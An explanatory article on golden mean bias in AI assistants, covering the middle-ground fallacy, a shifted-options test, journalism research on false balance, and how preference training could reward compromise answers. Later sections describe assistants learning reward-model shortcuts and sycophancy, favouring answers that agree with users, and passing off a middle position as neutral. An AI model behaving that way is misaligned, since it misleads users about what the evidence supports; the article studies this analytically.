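# Golden mean bias: do language models favour the middle position on contested questions?

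## What golden mean bias is and how to recognise it

Golden mean bias is the tendency to favour an option because it lies between the others on offer, rather than because the evidence supports it. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude would show the bias if it recommended the middle figure in a dispute over the right level of a tax just because it was in the middle. Logicians call the underlying error the argument to moderation, or the middle ground fallacy. The error is to infer that a view is true, or a policy best, because it lies between two opposed views. For example, if an engineer calculates that a bridge will bear 10 tonnes and a haulier insists that it will bear 40, the weight limit should not be set at 25 just because that is halfway between the two figures.

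The middle view may be correct. The fallacy is holding it because it is in the middle. One moderate answer from an assistant is therefore weak evidence of bias, since the assistant may have good grounds for it.

Developers build an assistant in two main stages. They first train a language model, a very large network of adjustable numbers, to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no settled way of answering questions. In the second stage, preference training, human or automated raters compare answers to the same question, and developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer the raters prefer. Developers usually train a second model, the reward model, on those comparisons and use its scores to guide the training. The assistant can learn the reward model's quirks. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that even strong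 reward models favour some answers because of their place in a list. If raters prefer moderate-sounding answers, the assistant could learn to favour them in the same way.

### Aristotle's mean is a different idea

The name "golden mean" comes from popular accounts of Aristotle, who taught that each virtue of character lies between a vice of excess and a vice of deficiency, as courage lies between rashness and cowardice. His theory is about dispositions to feel and act, and it does not imply that the truth lies between two people's views when they disagree.

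Aristotle also did not think that anyone could find the mean by arithmetic. At *Nicomachean Ethics 1106a25*, he writes that if ten pounds of food are too much for an athlete and two pounds too little, it does not follow that the trainer should order six, the midpoint, because six would be too little for the wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner. The right amount of food depends on the athlete, and the right amount of a feeling likewise depends on the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* explains that the right amount of anger is whatever fits the seriousness of the situation, which is sometimes a great deal. Aristotle thought that some acts, such as murder and theft, have no right amount.

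The philosopher Bernard Williams thought the doctrine "better forgotten", in part because he read it as a depressing recommendation of moderation. *Aristotle's Doctrine of the Mean* (1987) replies that this is unfair to Aristotle, who compared the virtuous person to an archer. An archer hits the target partly by avoiding the extremes, but also by allowing for wind and distance. Whether or not the doctrine is sound ethics, Aristotle's trainer would not have golden mean bias, because adding a fourteen-pound meal to the menu would not change what Milo ought to eat.

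### Four behaviours that look alike

Suppose a user asks whether the country should tax carbon dioxide at $100 a tonne, as some parties want, or not at all, as others want. A reader might consider all the invented answers below "balanced".

| Behaviour | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| Endorsing a middle position | "A tax of about $50 is the most reasonable course. It avoids the inaction of one side and the excess of the other." |
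| Giving both sides equal space | "Supporters argue that the tax would cut emissions cheaply. Opponents argue that it would raise household bills and drive factories abroad." |
| Hedging | "A $100 tax is probably worth having, although estimates of climate damage vary widely and much depends on how the government spends the money." |
| Declining to answer | "This is a political question and I would rather not take a side." |

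Only the answer recommending $50 endorses a middle position, and it is suspect because of its reasoning. If the reason given had been that $50 is the best estimate of the harm a tonne does, the answer might have been wrong, but it would not have been an argument to moderation. Giving two claims equal space is false balance, a familiar fault of news reporting, when the evidence for them is unequal. The hedged answer supports one of the extremes. Real answers often mix these behaviours, for instance by setting out both sides at equal length and then closing with a compromise.

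Researchers draw the lines between these kinds of answer in different places, so the rate of "neutral" or "hedged" answers in one study can rarely be compared with the rate in another. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) counts "I think both sides have real merit" as taking a position, and groups answers that only describe the sides with deflections in a separate class. *Clash of Languages* (2026) uses a five-point hedging scale that counts opposing arguments as hedging, so the two-sided answer in the table could score high without expressing any doubt. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of texts on issues in the Swedish election, labels refusals separately but gives neutral and ambivalent texts a single label. Most of GPT's texts were neutral or ambivalent on 77 of the 107 issues, but this doesn't show how often, if ever, GPT recommended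 a middle policy.

A questionnaire score near the middle does not always reflect a moderate view. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) points out that a middle box marked "maybe" is ambiguous, and ticking it is not the same as declining to answer. According to *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a model's average can also fall in the centre either because it picks moderate answers or because it picks strong answers in opposite directions that cancel out. One very small model in that study scored near the centre mainly because the content of the questions had little effect on its choices. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites earlier research finding that language models that grade other people's work tend to bunch their scores around the middle of the scale. This is a habit in how they use scales and need not reflect any view about the subject.

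An answer that contains no opinion of the model's own is only weak evidence that the model has no leaning. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) put 220 contested questions to six models. On public policy, two declined to reach a verdict and three adopted the user's position. The most compliant model followed the user's politics almost perfectly, but the researchers could still use its internal activity to identify which side the model itself took, with 88% accuracy against a baseline of 53%.

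### The shifted-options test

Since the bias concerns the reason for a choice, a tester needs to change which option is in the middle while keeping the evidence the same. The shifted-options test does this by asking the same question with a different range of options. For example, an assistant might recommend $50 when offered carbon taxes of $0, $50 and $100 a tonne, then recommend $100 in a fresh conversation when offered $50, $100 and $150. Its recommendation has moved with the middle option, although nothing about the climate or the economy has changed.

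A model can change its answer between the two lists without being biased. If its considered view were $140, it would take $100 from the first list and $150 from the second, because $150 is closer to its view. The biased model, however, prefers $50 to $100 on one list and $100 to $50 on the other, although both lists contain both figures. A fixed view could explain this only if it were very close to $75, where the two figures are about equally good. A third list of $100, $150 and $200 distinguishes that view from bias, because a model with a view of $75 will take $100 and a model that follows the middle will take $150.

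Models answer with some randomness, so the tester repeats each question many times and compares proportions. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) states a principle from choice theory, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, as a ratio. The odds between two options, P(A)/P(B), should not depend on what else is on the list. Suppose that in 100 runs with the first list the model picks $0 twenty times, $50 sixty times and $100 twenty times. The odds of $50 against $100 are three to one. If the model then picks $150 in 20 of 100 runs with the second list, the other 80 should split 60 to 20 in favour of $50. A model that follows the middle would split them 20 to 60, a ninefold change in the odds. People also violate the principle, for various reasons, and a near-duplicate of one option is enough to disturb the ratio, so a violation counts as golden mean bias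 only if the shift is towards the new middle.

Psychologists ran tests of this kind on people long before anyone ran them on language models. In *Prospect Relativity*, Stewart, Chater and colleagues (2003) asked students what various gambles were worth to them. One group named its own prices. Another group chose from four prices, which were either all below or all above the first group's average. If the students had fixed valuations, their choices should have clustered at the end of the list nearest to that average, with more than half of them on the top price of the low list, or on the bottom price of the high list, or both. Neither happened, and choices were spread across both lists in much the same pattern, with a preference for the central prices.

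The effect can be large. In *Relativistic financial decisions*, Vlaev, Chater and Stewart (2007) cite an example in which people valued a 50% chance of winning £200. Those who could choose between £40, £50, £60 and £70 most often chose £60, while those whose options ran from £90 to £120 most often chose £100. They also describe a pension study by Benartzi and Thaler in which investors found the same plan the least attractive of three when it was at the top of the range and the most attractive when it was in the middle. Researchers call this preference for middle options the compromise effect. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports strong signs of it in GPT-4's choice of job candidates and weaker signs in the older GPT-3.5.

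A serious complication is that a list of options can carry information. Someone chose those numbers, and people reasonably guess that the middle of a scale is near normal. *Response scales* describes experiments in which one group reported its daily television viewing on a scale that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and another used a scale that began where the first one ended. The group with the lower scale reported less viewing. It also gave a lower estimate of how much other people watched, which suggests that respondents treated the scale as a clue about the population.

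An assistant could do the same with carbon taxes, so some movement is rational. Suppose it estimates $60 from the evidence alone, then gives the middle of the list, *m*, a weight *w* as a hint about informed opinion. Its revised estimate is (1 − *w*) × 60 + *w* × *m*. With a weight of 0.2, the estimate is $58 after the first list and $68 after the second, and $50 is the nearest option both times. It would switch to $100 only if the estimate passed $75, which requires *w* to exceed 0.375. A model trained on a large literature about carbon prices has little reason to give three numbers in a user's question that much weight.

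Following the options offered is much easier to justify when a model has no information about the subject. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested whether mentioning a number beforehand would shift the estimates of one open model, gpt-oss-120B. The number had no effect on quantities the model had information about and an almost total effect on invented ones, where, as Bose notes, it was the only signal. The shifted-options test is therefore most informative on well-documented questions. A careful tester would also state that the figures were drawn at random and would shuffle their order. Otherwise the middle figure tends to appear in the middle of the list, and a bias towards that position could be mistaken for a bias towards moderate answers.

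### When the middle is the right answer

Sometimes the fact that an answer lies between two estimates is a good reason to favour it. If two surveyors measure a hill independently, each with a typical error of 10 metres and no shared bias, the average of their figures has a typical error of 10/√2, or about 7 metres. With *n* surveyors the error falls to 10/√*n*. But averaging does not remove an error the surveyors share, such as one from a faulty instrument. And if one of the two surveyors guesses by eye, with a typical error of 30 metres, the simple average has a typical error of about 16 metres, which is worse than using the other surveyor's figure alone.

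Campaigners in a political dispute know each other's positions and choose their own partly for effect, so the two sides' positions are seldom independent estimates of the right answer. If everyone expects the arbiter to split the difference between a tax of $0 and one of $100, the side that wants the tax can ask for $200 and move the midpoint from $50 to $100 without producing any new evidence.

A compromise can also be justified as a settlement. A $50 tax that both parties will leave in place may do more good than a $100 tax that the next government repeals, because firms can plan around it. This argument depends on facts about the parties that a reader can check. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a compromise as an option that keeps at least one core aim from each side. The researchers added such a compromise,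 and another alternative that changed the terms of the conflict, to 307 two-sided moral dilemmas. When people had written the added options, human participants chose the compromise 35% of the time and 15 language models chose it 26% of the time. When GPT-5 had written them, the figures were 38% and 52%. Preferring compromises that preserve what both sides care about is not a fallacy, and people do it too. The jump among the models is stranger. It may be due to wording, but the two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

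It also matters whether a dispute is about facts or values, and most policy questions involve both. For example, how much damage a tonne of carbon dioxide will do over the next century is a question of fact, even if the answer is uncertain, while how much people today should pay to prevent that damage is a question of value. The range of opinion among politicians has no bearing on the factual question, so a good answer reports what the evidence supports and how strongly. Assistants can do this. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, the systems most often responded to questions about climate change by stating the scientific consensus as fact.

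Measurement cannot settle the part of a contested question that concerns values. Pradhan and colleagues argue that when a question has no correct answer, accuracy no longer applies, and what matters is whose judgment the user is receiving. An assistant that calls the middle option "the most reasonable" on such a question is still making a judgment, which the user may well mistake for neutrality. The shifted-options test also works here, because the tester can notice that the assistant's recommendation changes with the list of options without knowing the right tax.

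## What research on journalism found about false balance

Long before AI assistants existed, most newspapers had settled on balance as the way to report contested questions. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) describes balance as presenting the views of legitimate spokespeople for each side of a dispute and giving them roughly equal attention. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) links the norm's rise to the growth of journalism as a profession, when objectivity set the new newspapers apart from the partisan press. Balance is also practical, because a reporter on a deadline often can't tell which of two scientists is right but can quote both accurately. For this reason, the communication researchers Dunwoody and Peters called balance "a surrogate for validity checks".

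Giving each side equal attention works fairly well in politics, where the dispute is often about what people want. In a dispute about facts, it suggests that the sides have equal evidence. It also benefits anyone who can supply a second side. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a plan, leaked in 1998, in which industry opponents of climate policy proposed to spend $600,000 on influencing journalists and to judge its success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

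A falsely balanced article shows golden mean bias only if it also recommends a position between the two sides. The geneticist Steve Jones invented an example in the BBC Trust's *review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC’s coverage of science* (2011). A mathematician announces that 2 + 2 = 4, a campaigner insists that it is 5, and the presenter concludes that it is "something like 4.5". Nearly all the research on journalism is about giving people like the campaigner equal time, and very little is about conclusions like the presenter's.

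### Newspaper coverage of global warming

Boykoff and Boykoff searched the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* for news stories about global warming from 1988 to 2002. They found 3,543, excluding opinion pieces and letters, and took every sixth for a sample of 636. They compared the coverage with the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

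Of the 340 articles on the cause of warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to it and the view that natural fluctuations could explain all of it. Another 35% mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution, which was closest to what the scientists were saying. About 6% emphasised doubt, and about 6% presented only the case for a human contribution. The researchers also coded 367 articles on what to do about warming, and 78% gave roughly equal attention to cautious, voluntary measures and urgent, mandatory ones.

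In 1988 and 1989 most coverage emphasised the human contribution. Balanced accounts became the most common kind from 1990, as the issue grew more political and a small group of sceptical spokespeople began appearing in the news. Boykoff and Boykoff treat the change as a distortion, but some of the early balanced articles may have been fair at the time. Jones, who has little patience with climate sceptics, wrote in 2011 that the scientific debate had been genuine two decades earlier. An evenly divided article from 1990 is therefore weaker evidence of false balance than one from 2002, but the 53% figure counts both alike.

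The 78% figure is harder to defend as a measure of bias. Boykoff and Boykoff count even-handed coverage of policy as a failing because, in their account, scientists agreed that immediate and mandatory action was necessary. The journalist John Fleck, writing on the blog Inkstain (2008), accepted that the study had found a real problem in how reporters described the science, but objected that it conflated scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. Fleck is right, because whether a government should compel companies to cut emissions depends partly on values, and a reporter who gives both answers equal space has not misreported a scientific finding.

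Fleck had also questioned whether the coverage did any harm. Counting articles does not show what readers took from them, and an earlier Inkstain post, *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), points to surveys in which Americans already strongly accepted that greenhouse gases were altering the climate.

McAllister and colleagues found 808 citations of the 2004 study since 2016, many of which used it as evidence of a continuing problem. To update it, they sampled 4,856 items published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 2,662 that expressed or implied a view about the cause of climate change, 90% accurately treated humans as the main driver, 150 (5.6%) were falsely balanced, and 113 denied or played down the human role.

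The two studies are not directly comparable. The later one covered different newspapers and included letters and editorials. It also counted articles as accurate if they simply assumed human-caused warming, such as a report on a senator's plans for a climate bill. A rough way to correct for this last difference is to divide the number of falsely balanced articles by the total number of articles in each study, including those that didn't discuss causes. The share still falls from about 28% to 3%, so the decline is probably real.

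The improvement was not steady or universal. Accurate coverage fell to 82% in 2010, after the hacking of climate scientists' emails at the University of East Anglia, and reached 96% in 2015, the year of the Paris climate agreement. Some of the least accurate newspapers denied or played down the human role in climate change more often than they gave false balance. Canada's *National Post* denied or played down that role in 20% of its relevant items and gave false balance in 9%, and the figures for Britain's *Daily Mail* were almost the same. McAllister and colleagues coded only views about causes, so their study provides no newer figure for policy.

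They also cite work by Brüggemann and Engesser on what replaced balance. Journalists still quoted contrarians but increasingly explained why the contrarian view was wrong, so newspapers could apparently stop treating both sides equally without leaving out the dissenters.

### What balanced articles do to readers

Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke tested how false balance affects readers, using the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. In *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2012), they randomly gave 320 undergraduates one of four articles: one with claims for and against a link, one with only claims for it, one with only claims against it, and one on an unrelated topic. The balanced article lowered students' confidence in the safety of vaccines, strengthened their impression that experts were unsure, and weakened their intention to vaccinate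 any children they might have. Their 2013 paper, *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, reports a similar result with 327 participants. Balanced coverage made readers less sure that vaccines did not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion*, describes two studies with more mixed results. In one, by Corbett and Durfee, a comment from a disagreeing expert had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed, but a mention of contradictory studies did have one. In the other, by Jensen and Hurley, conflicting articles made readers see more uncertainty on one issue and less on another.

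If readers have only a balanced article to go on, it is sensible for them to assume that the reporter quoted two sides because experts are divided. People reason in much the same way when they take a scale of television-viewing hours as a clue to what is normal.

Participants in Koehler's experiments all saw the actual distribution of expert opinion, so this excuse does not apply to them. In one experiment, 393 Americans each saw a statement about economics and what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. Some participants saw only these figures. Others also saw a comment from one economist on each side, clearly labelled as such.

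The two quoted comments added nothing to the full count in the figures, but participants who saw the comments thought there was less agreement among the economists on the two statements that nearly all the panel accepted. They were also less inclined to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the two statements that divided the panel.

The effect was modest. In three further experiments, participants estimated films' overall review scores from counts of positive, mixed and negative reviews, and some also saw excerpts from the best and worst reviews. In one experiment, the excerpts narrowed the average gap between estimates for well-reviewed and mediocre films from 35.4 points out of 100 to 34.3. In another, which ensured that participants read the excerpts by having them rate each one, the gap shrank from 35.1 points to 30.5. Koehler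 suggests that the effect could be larger in ordinary news, where a vivid quotation may get more attention than a statistic.

One of Koehler's possible explanations resembles golden mean bias. Two opposed comments may lead people to picture the experts as two camps, and people who divide a range of possibilities into two tend to move towards giving each half equal weight. Alternatively, readers may fail to discount a comment that someone selected because it was unusual, or seeing a disagreement may just make them less confident. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. Even if the first is correct, it concerns people's estimates of how experts divide, and a person could think economists are evenly split on a carbon tax without favouring a compromise on the tax.

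Critics of balanced reporting have proposed weight-of-evidence reporting, in which journalists still report opposing views but also say where most of the evidence and experts stand. Imundo (2021) and the psychologist David Rapp tested this in three experiments on climate change, which Northwestern University (2022) publicised as a study of "bothsidesism". Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert consensus, even when the consensus view appeared beside it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. Estimates did not drop among participants who then read a statement about the weight of evidence, and some of their beliefs and perceptions moved closer to the scientific consensus.

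Imundo and Rapp compared people who read a weight-of-evidence statement with people who didn't, and found that the statement helped. Koehler gave weight-of-evidence figures to all his participants and varied only the comments, which still had some influence. The two results are compatible, because such a statement can greatly reduce the distortion without eliminating it. Its presentation may also matter. Koehler cites vaccine research in which figures for expert agreement did more to protect readers' own beliefs when a photograph of scientists accompanied them.

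The evidence that balanced coverage makes experts look more divided is stronger than the evidence that it changes what readers themselves believe. Dixon and Clarke found both effects. Koehler studied only the first and collected participants' own opinions mainly as a statistical control.

### What the BBC tried to change

The BBC Trust, which then oversaw Britain's public broadcaster, commissioned Jones to assess the broadcaster's science coverage and researchers at Imperial College London to analyse the content. Jones thought the coverage was generally excellent, but found that programme makers sometimes applied the rules on impartiality too rigidly and gave undue attention to marginal opinion. In a 2010 radio item on genetically modified potatoes, for example, a campaigner in the studio made a series of inaccurate claims, and the programme moved on without a scientist there to answer them.

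Jones also recalled the scare over whether the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, caused autism. Experts had thoroughly discredited that claim by the height of the scare, but according to a survey at the time, most people thought that because the media had given both sides equal time, there must be equal evidence for both. The survey can't prove that the coverage was responsible, but Dixon and Clarke later produced the same inference in their experiments.

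The BBC Trust asked programme makers to make clear to the audience what was well-established fact and what was opinion. It also wanted them to apply a new guideline on "due weight", under which a view's prominence would depend on its standing, though critics would still appear. BBC managers agreed to appoint a science editor for news, set up a forum for science programme makers from different departments, and offer training on impartiality in science.

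It is not clear how much changed. Koehler notes that the BBC later held workshops for reporters about false balance. But in 2014 Jones complained that the corporation was still making the same mistakes and, according to *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’* (Ponsford, 2014), accused its news department of failing to act on the review.

Jones showed some of the same habit when he remarked in the review that the BBC was annoying both sides of the climate debate and was "achieving a measure of impartiality by so doing". This may have been partly a joke, but it is a poor argument, because the presenter who settled on 4.5 would also have annoyed both sides.

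### Who decides that a debate is over?

Several people at the BBC told Jones that this approach had its own danger. John Bridcut, who had written an earlier report on impartiality for the corporation, said it was hard to know when a debate had ended. He thought the BBC should not close down an argument, on climate change or anything else, while intelligent and articulate opponents remained. Ceri Thomas, who edited the radio programme *Today*, thought that journalists naturally want to challenge orthodoxy and that a correct orthodoxy should be able to withstand its critics.

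Expert consensus is sometimes wrong. Jones discussed the case of stomach ulcers, which doctors used to blame on stress. When two Australian scientists argued that bacteria were responsible, news organisations ignored the idea, which seemed eccentric. The scientists later won a Nobel Prize. An editor who allocated coverage by counting the experts on each side would have given their idea very little time.

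The case is weaker evidence against weight-of-evidence reporting than it first appears. Journalists failed the Australians by leaving them out. They could have followed the weight of evidence and still reported that most doctors blamed stress, that two researchers disagreed, and what the two had found. Bridcut thought that dissenters should get a hearing but not necessarily equal time, and called the search for a "middle way" between competing views futile.

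The more serious difficulty is that weight-of-evidence reporting asks reporters to judge which scientific claims are well supported, when they adopted balance partly because they could not check such claims. Counting experts is easier than assessing their evidence, but it gives editors an acceptable reason to stop asking questions and repeats any mistakes the experts share.

The Imperial College analysis suggests that the BBC was already asking too few outside scientists to comment on new research. Felicity Mellor, who led it, told Gallagher (2011), in *BBC science coverage*, that most reports contained no balancing voice. Only one in eight broadcast items about new research included a comment from a scientist unconnected with the work. When *Today* covered a new test for dementia, the presenters tried it themselves but never asked how often it wrongly identified healthy people as ill, although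 it often did. More scrutiny from informed scientists would have improved that item, but adding a campaigner against dementia tests would not. A newsroom can give false balance to a few famous controversies and still be too deferential on everything else, and only telling editors to give critics less time would make the deference worse.

### From newspapers to assistants

The finding about readers probably partly applies to assistants. A user who gets two equally long paragraphs, one for each side, may well conclude that experts are evenly divided, especially on an unfamiliar subject. But this kind of answer is harder to excuse in an assistant than in a reporter, because the assistant's training data may include much of the relevant research, and assistants can often say plainly what the evidence supports, as many do on climate change.

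An assistant also gives one synthesised answer in its own voice. Newspaper readers can see that a physicist said one thing and a lobbyist another, and weigh the claims accordingly. An assistant that writes "some argue" and "others argue" leaves out the names and often the numbers, so the user must infer from the wording how strong each side is. Research on official statements is therefore a closer comparison than research on staged disagreements. In 2025 the main US public health agency, the CDC, changed its statement on vaccines and autism from a report of scientific consensus to one that emphasised uncertainty. The University of Copenhagen (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read different versions. Even without an opposing expert, those who saw the uncertain wording thought the risk of side effects was higher and expressed more uncertainty, according to Nautilus.

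Unlike a newspaper reader, however, the user can ask an assistant how many experts hold each view or what the best evidence is. This helps only if the user suspects that the first answer left something out. Koehler's participants saw the full count of experts on each side, and two short quotations still affected their judgment. So a correction later in the conversation might not undo the first impression, though none of these studies tested this.

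A reporter who follows the norm of balance quotes both sides and leaves the reader to decide. Users often ask an assistant to decide for them, and it may wrongly tell them that a position midway between the two sides is the most reasonable. Newspapers' rules discouraged reporters from making this mistake by keeping their verdicts out of the news pages. Studies of journalism can't establish how often assistants make it, or explain why they would, because assistants have no deadlines or professional code. Any habit of splitting the difference would have to come from their training.

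## Why preference training could reward the middle answer

Preference training could give a model a habit of choosing the middle position even if no rater has that habit. Raters disagree about contested questions, but training combines their choices into one score for each answer, and the highest-scoring answer can be one that few raters like best.

### From comparisons to scores

To turn raters' choices between pairs of answers into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical method for ranking competitors from paired contests. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the chance that a rater prefers A is

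P(A beats B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)).

The chance that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a win rate of P implies a gap of ln(P/(1 − P)). If an answer wins 60% of its comparisons with another, its score is therefore higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model learns to predict these scores from the text of the answers, so it can also score answers that no rater has seen.

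When developers train the assistant on these scores, they add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because training on the score alone tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. If the penalty has strength β, each answer's ideal share of the output is its starting share multiplied by exp(score/β), rescaled so that all the shares add up to 100%.

### Five raters and three answers

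Suppose positions on a policy run from 0 to 100, and five raters hold views at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. They compare answers that recommend 10, 50 and 90, and each prefers the answer nearest their own view. The raters at 0 and 25 like 10 best, those at 75 and 100 like 90 best, and only the rater at 50 likes the middle answer best.

When the middle answer is compared with 10, however, the raters at 75 and 100, who would prefer 90, choose it as the closer of the two, and it wins 3 to 2. It beats 90 by the same margin. The answers at 10 and 90 tie with each other because the rater at 50 is equally far from both. The table shows the result with equal starting shares and a penalty strength of 0.1.

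| Answer | Win rate against 10 | Win rate against 50 | Win rate against 90 | Score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | 40% | 50% | 0 | 33% | 2% |
| 50 | 60% | – | 60% | 0.41 | 33% | 97% |
| 90 | 50% | 40% | – | 0 | 33% | 2% |

Dividing the score by the penalty strength of 0.1 multiplies the middle answer's weight by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, which turns a modest lead in votes into near-total dominance. With a penalty strength of 1, its share would rise only to 43%.

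The economist Duncan Black published the general result behind these votes in 1948. If everyone's views lie on one line and each person prefers the nearest option, the option nearest the median person beats every other in a majority vote. Suppose X is the answer nearest the median rater and Y is any rival to its right. Everyone to the left of the halfway point between X and Y prefers X. That group includes the median rater, who is closer to X, and everyone to the median rater's left, so it is a majority.

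The winning answer is therefore the one closest to the median rater, which may not be the middle answer. If the rater at 75 moves to 10, the median view drops from 50 to 25. The answer at 10 now beats the middle one 3 to 2, and with the same penalty it ends up with about 81% of the output. The same mechanism can thus make a model lean to one side, though the model might still seem moderate to its raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a model trained on the pooled choices of an unrepresentative group of contractors does not follow society's preferences.

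This calculation does not include evidence. If the best research supported 90, the answer at 50 would still win the original contest unless the research had changed the raters' minds.

### Average wins instead of majorities

Black's theorem concerns majorities, but Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting measure that here means an answer's average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, raters who compare every pair equally often, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Majority rule and Borda count both favour the middle answer in the original example, where it wins 60% of its comparisons on average and the outer answers each win 45%.

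The rules can also disagree, sometimes in favour of the middle answer. Suppose the second group of raters, who preferred 10 to 50 by 3 to 2, also compares a fourth answer at 80. Their views haven't changed, so the majority still prefers 10 to 50. But the answer at 50 beats the new answer 4 to 1, while the answer at 10 beats it only 3 to 2. The average win rate of the middle answer therefore rises from 60% to 67%, and that of the answer at 10 falls from 65% to 63%. The middle answer now has the top score, and with the same penalty it makes up about three quarters of the output.

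An answer that no rater likes best has decided the winner. This resembles a failure of the shifted-options test, except that the extra option is in the training data rather than in a user's question. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) objects to standard preference training partly because an irrelevant option can change the outcome and the method doesn't reliably choose an answer that would beat every other.

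Borda counting also does not account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an admissions assistant whose users are mostly well-off students. Information about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students, slightly inconveniences the majority and is vital to the minority, yet training would teach the assistant to leave it out. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that repeated comparisons that follow one person's Bradley-Terry model would reveal the strength of that person's preferences, but it is not obvious that comparisons pooled from different people are as useful. In the five-rater example, the raters at 0 and 100 would cast the same votes whether they found the compromise quite tolerable or almost as bad as defeat.

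The proof also assumes that a reward model can give each answer any score, but real reward models compute scores from features of the text, which limits the scores they can give. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that several restricted kinds of reward model can score B above A even when every voter prefers A. Their "voters" are principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which some developers use to guide comparisons. Fitting the more common comparisons can make the model fit rarer ones worse. Under certain assumptions, spreading the comparisons evenly makes the simplest reward models follow unanimous preferences, though their scores can still contradict a consistent majority. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that makes both errors less often than the Bradley-Terry method.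 The five-rater result is therefore a tendency that an actual reward model might not show.

### A median view or a taste for the middle

Even if training works exactly as in the example, the assistant wouldn't necessarily have golden mean bias. It would have learned to recommend 50 because the median rater liked 50, and would still recommend 50 if a user offered it 50, 90 and 130. It would therefore pass the shifted-options test, even though its view came from raters' preferences rather than evidence.

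To acquire the bias, the assistant would have to learn a more general rule. The reward model is trained on many questions and needs features that predict raters' choices across all of them. If the winning answers often include claims of balance, or begin by rejecting two extremes, the reward model could learn to score that wording highly on any subject. Training would then reward the assistant for presenting whatever lies between the user's options as the sensible choice.

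Reward models do pick up shortcuts like this. *One Bias After Another* tested five of them for biases related to length, expressed uncertainty and writing style, and found several in each. Correcting a bias can also go too far. An older model favoured long-winded answers, and developers trained several newer ones on data selected to remove that preference. Some of the newer models then preferred concise wrong answers to wordy correct ones. But the study did not test whether reward models favour compromise wording, so this step of the argument is plausible but unproven. Comparing models before and after training is a better way to check it.

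Raters themselves might favour the middle answer because of the compromise effect, but only if developers show them at least three answers at once. A pair of answers has no middle option.

### When raters are not choosing the nearest answer

The theorem requires views to lie on one line, but many policy questions have several dimensions. People who agree about the level of a carbon tax may disagree about who should pay it or how the government should spend the money. With more than one dimension, often no answer beats all the others.

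Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. As *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) explains, a reward model cannot represent this cycle, because scores always put the answers in order. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score, so training favours none of them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), crediting Dai and Fleisig, notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas an assistant can write endlessly many answers, and the model that writes them changes as developers collect more data.

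The example also assumes that the reward model has no information about which rater is judging. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this missing information "hidden context", and their averaging result applies only to what is hidden. A user who begins "I've campaigned for a carbon tax for years" has revealed a view. If such users reward answers close to their own views, the reward model can learn to favour answers that agree with each user, which produces sycophancy instead of moderation. How far raters' preferences push an assistant towards the middle may therefore depend on how much their questions reveal about their views.

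In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much raters prefer answers that agree with the user in three datasets. HH-RLHF contains crowdworkers' choices of the more helpful answer, Chatbot Arena contains votes from users of a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices among four answers by people in five countries. An automated grader placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation of the user's claim. The researchers then took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

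| Claims in the user's message | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |

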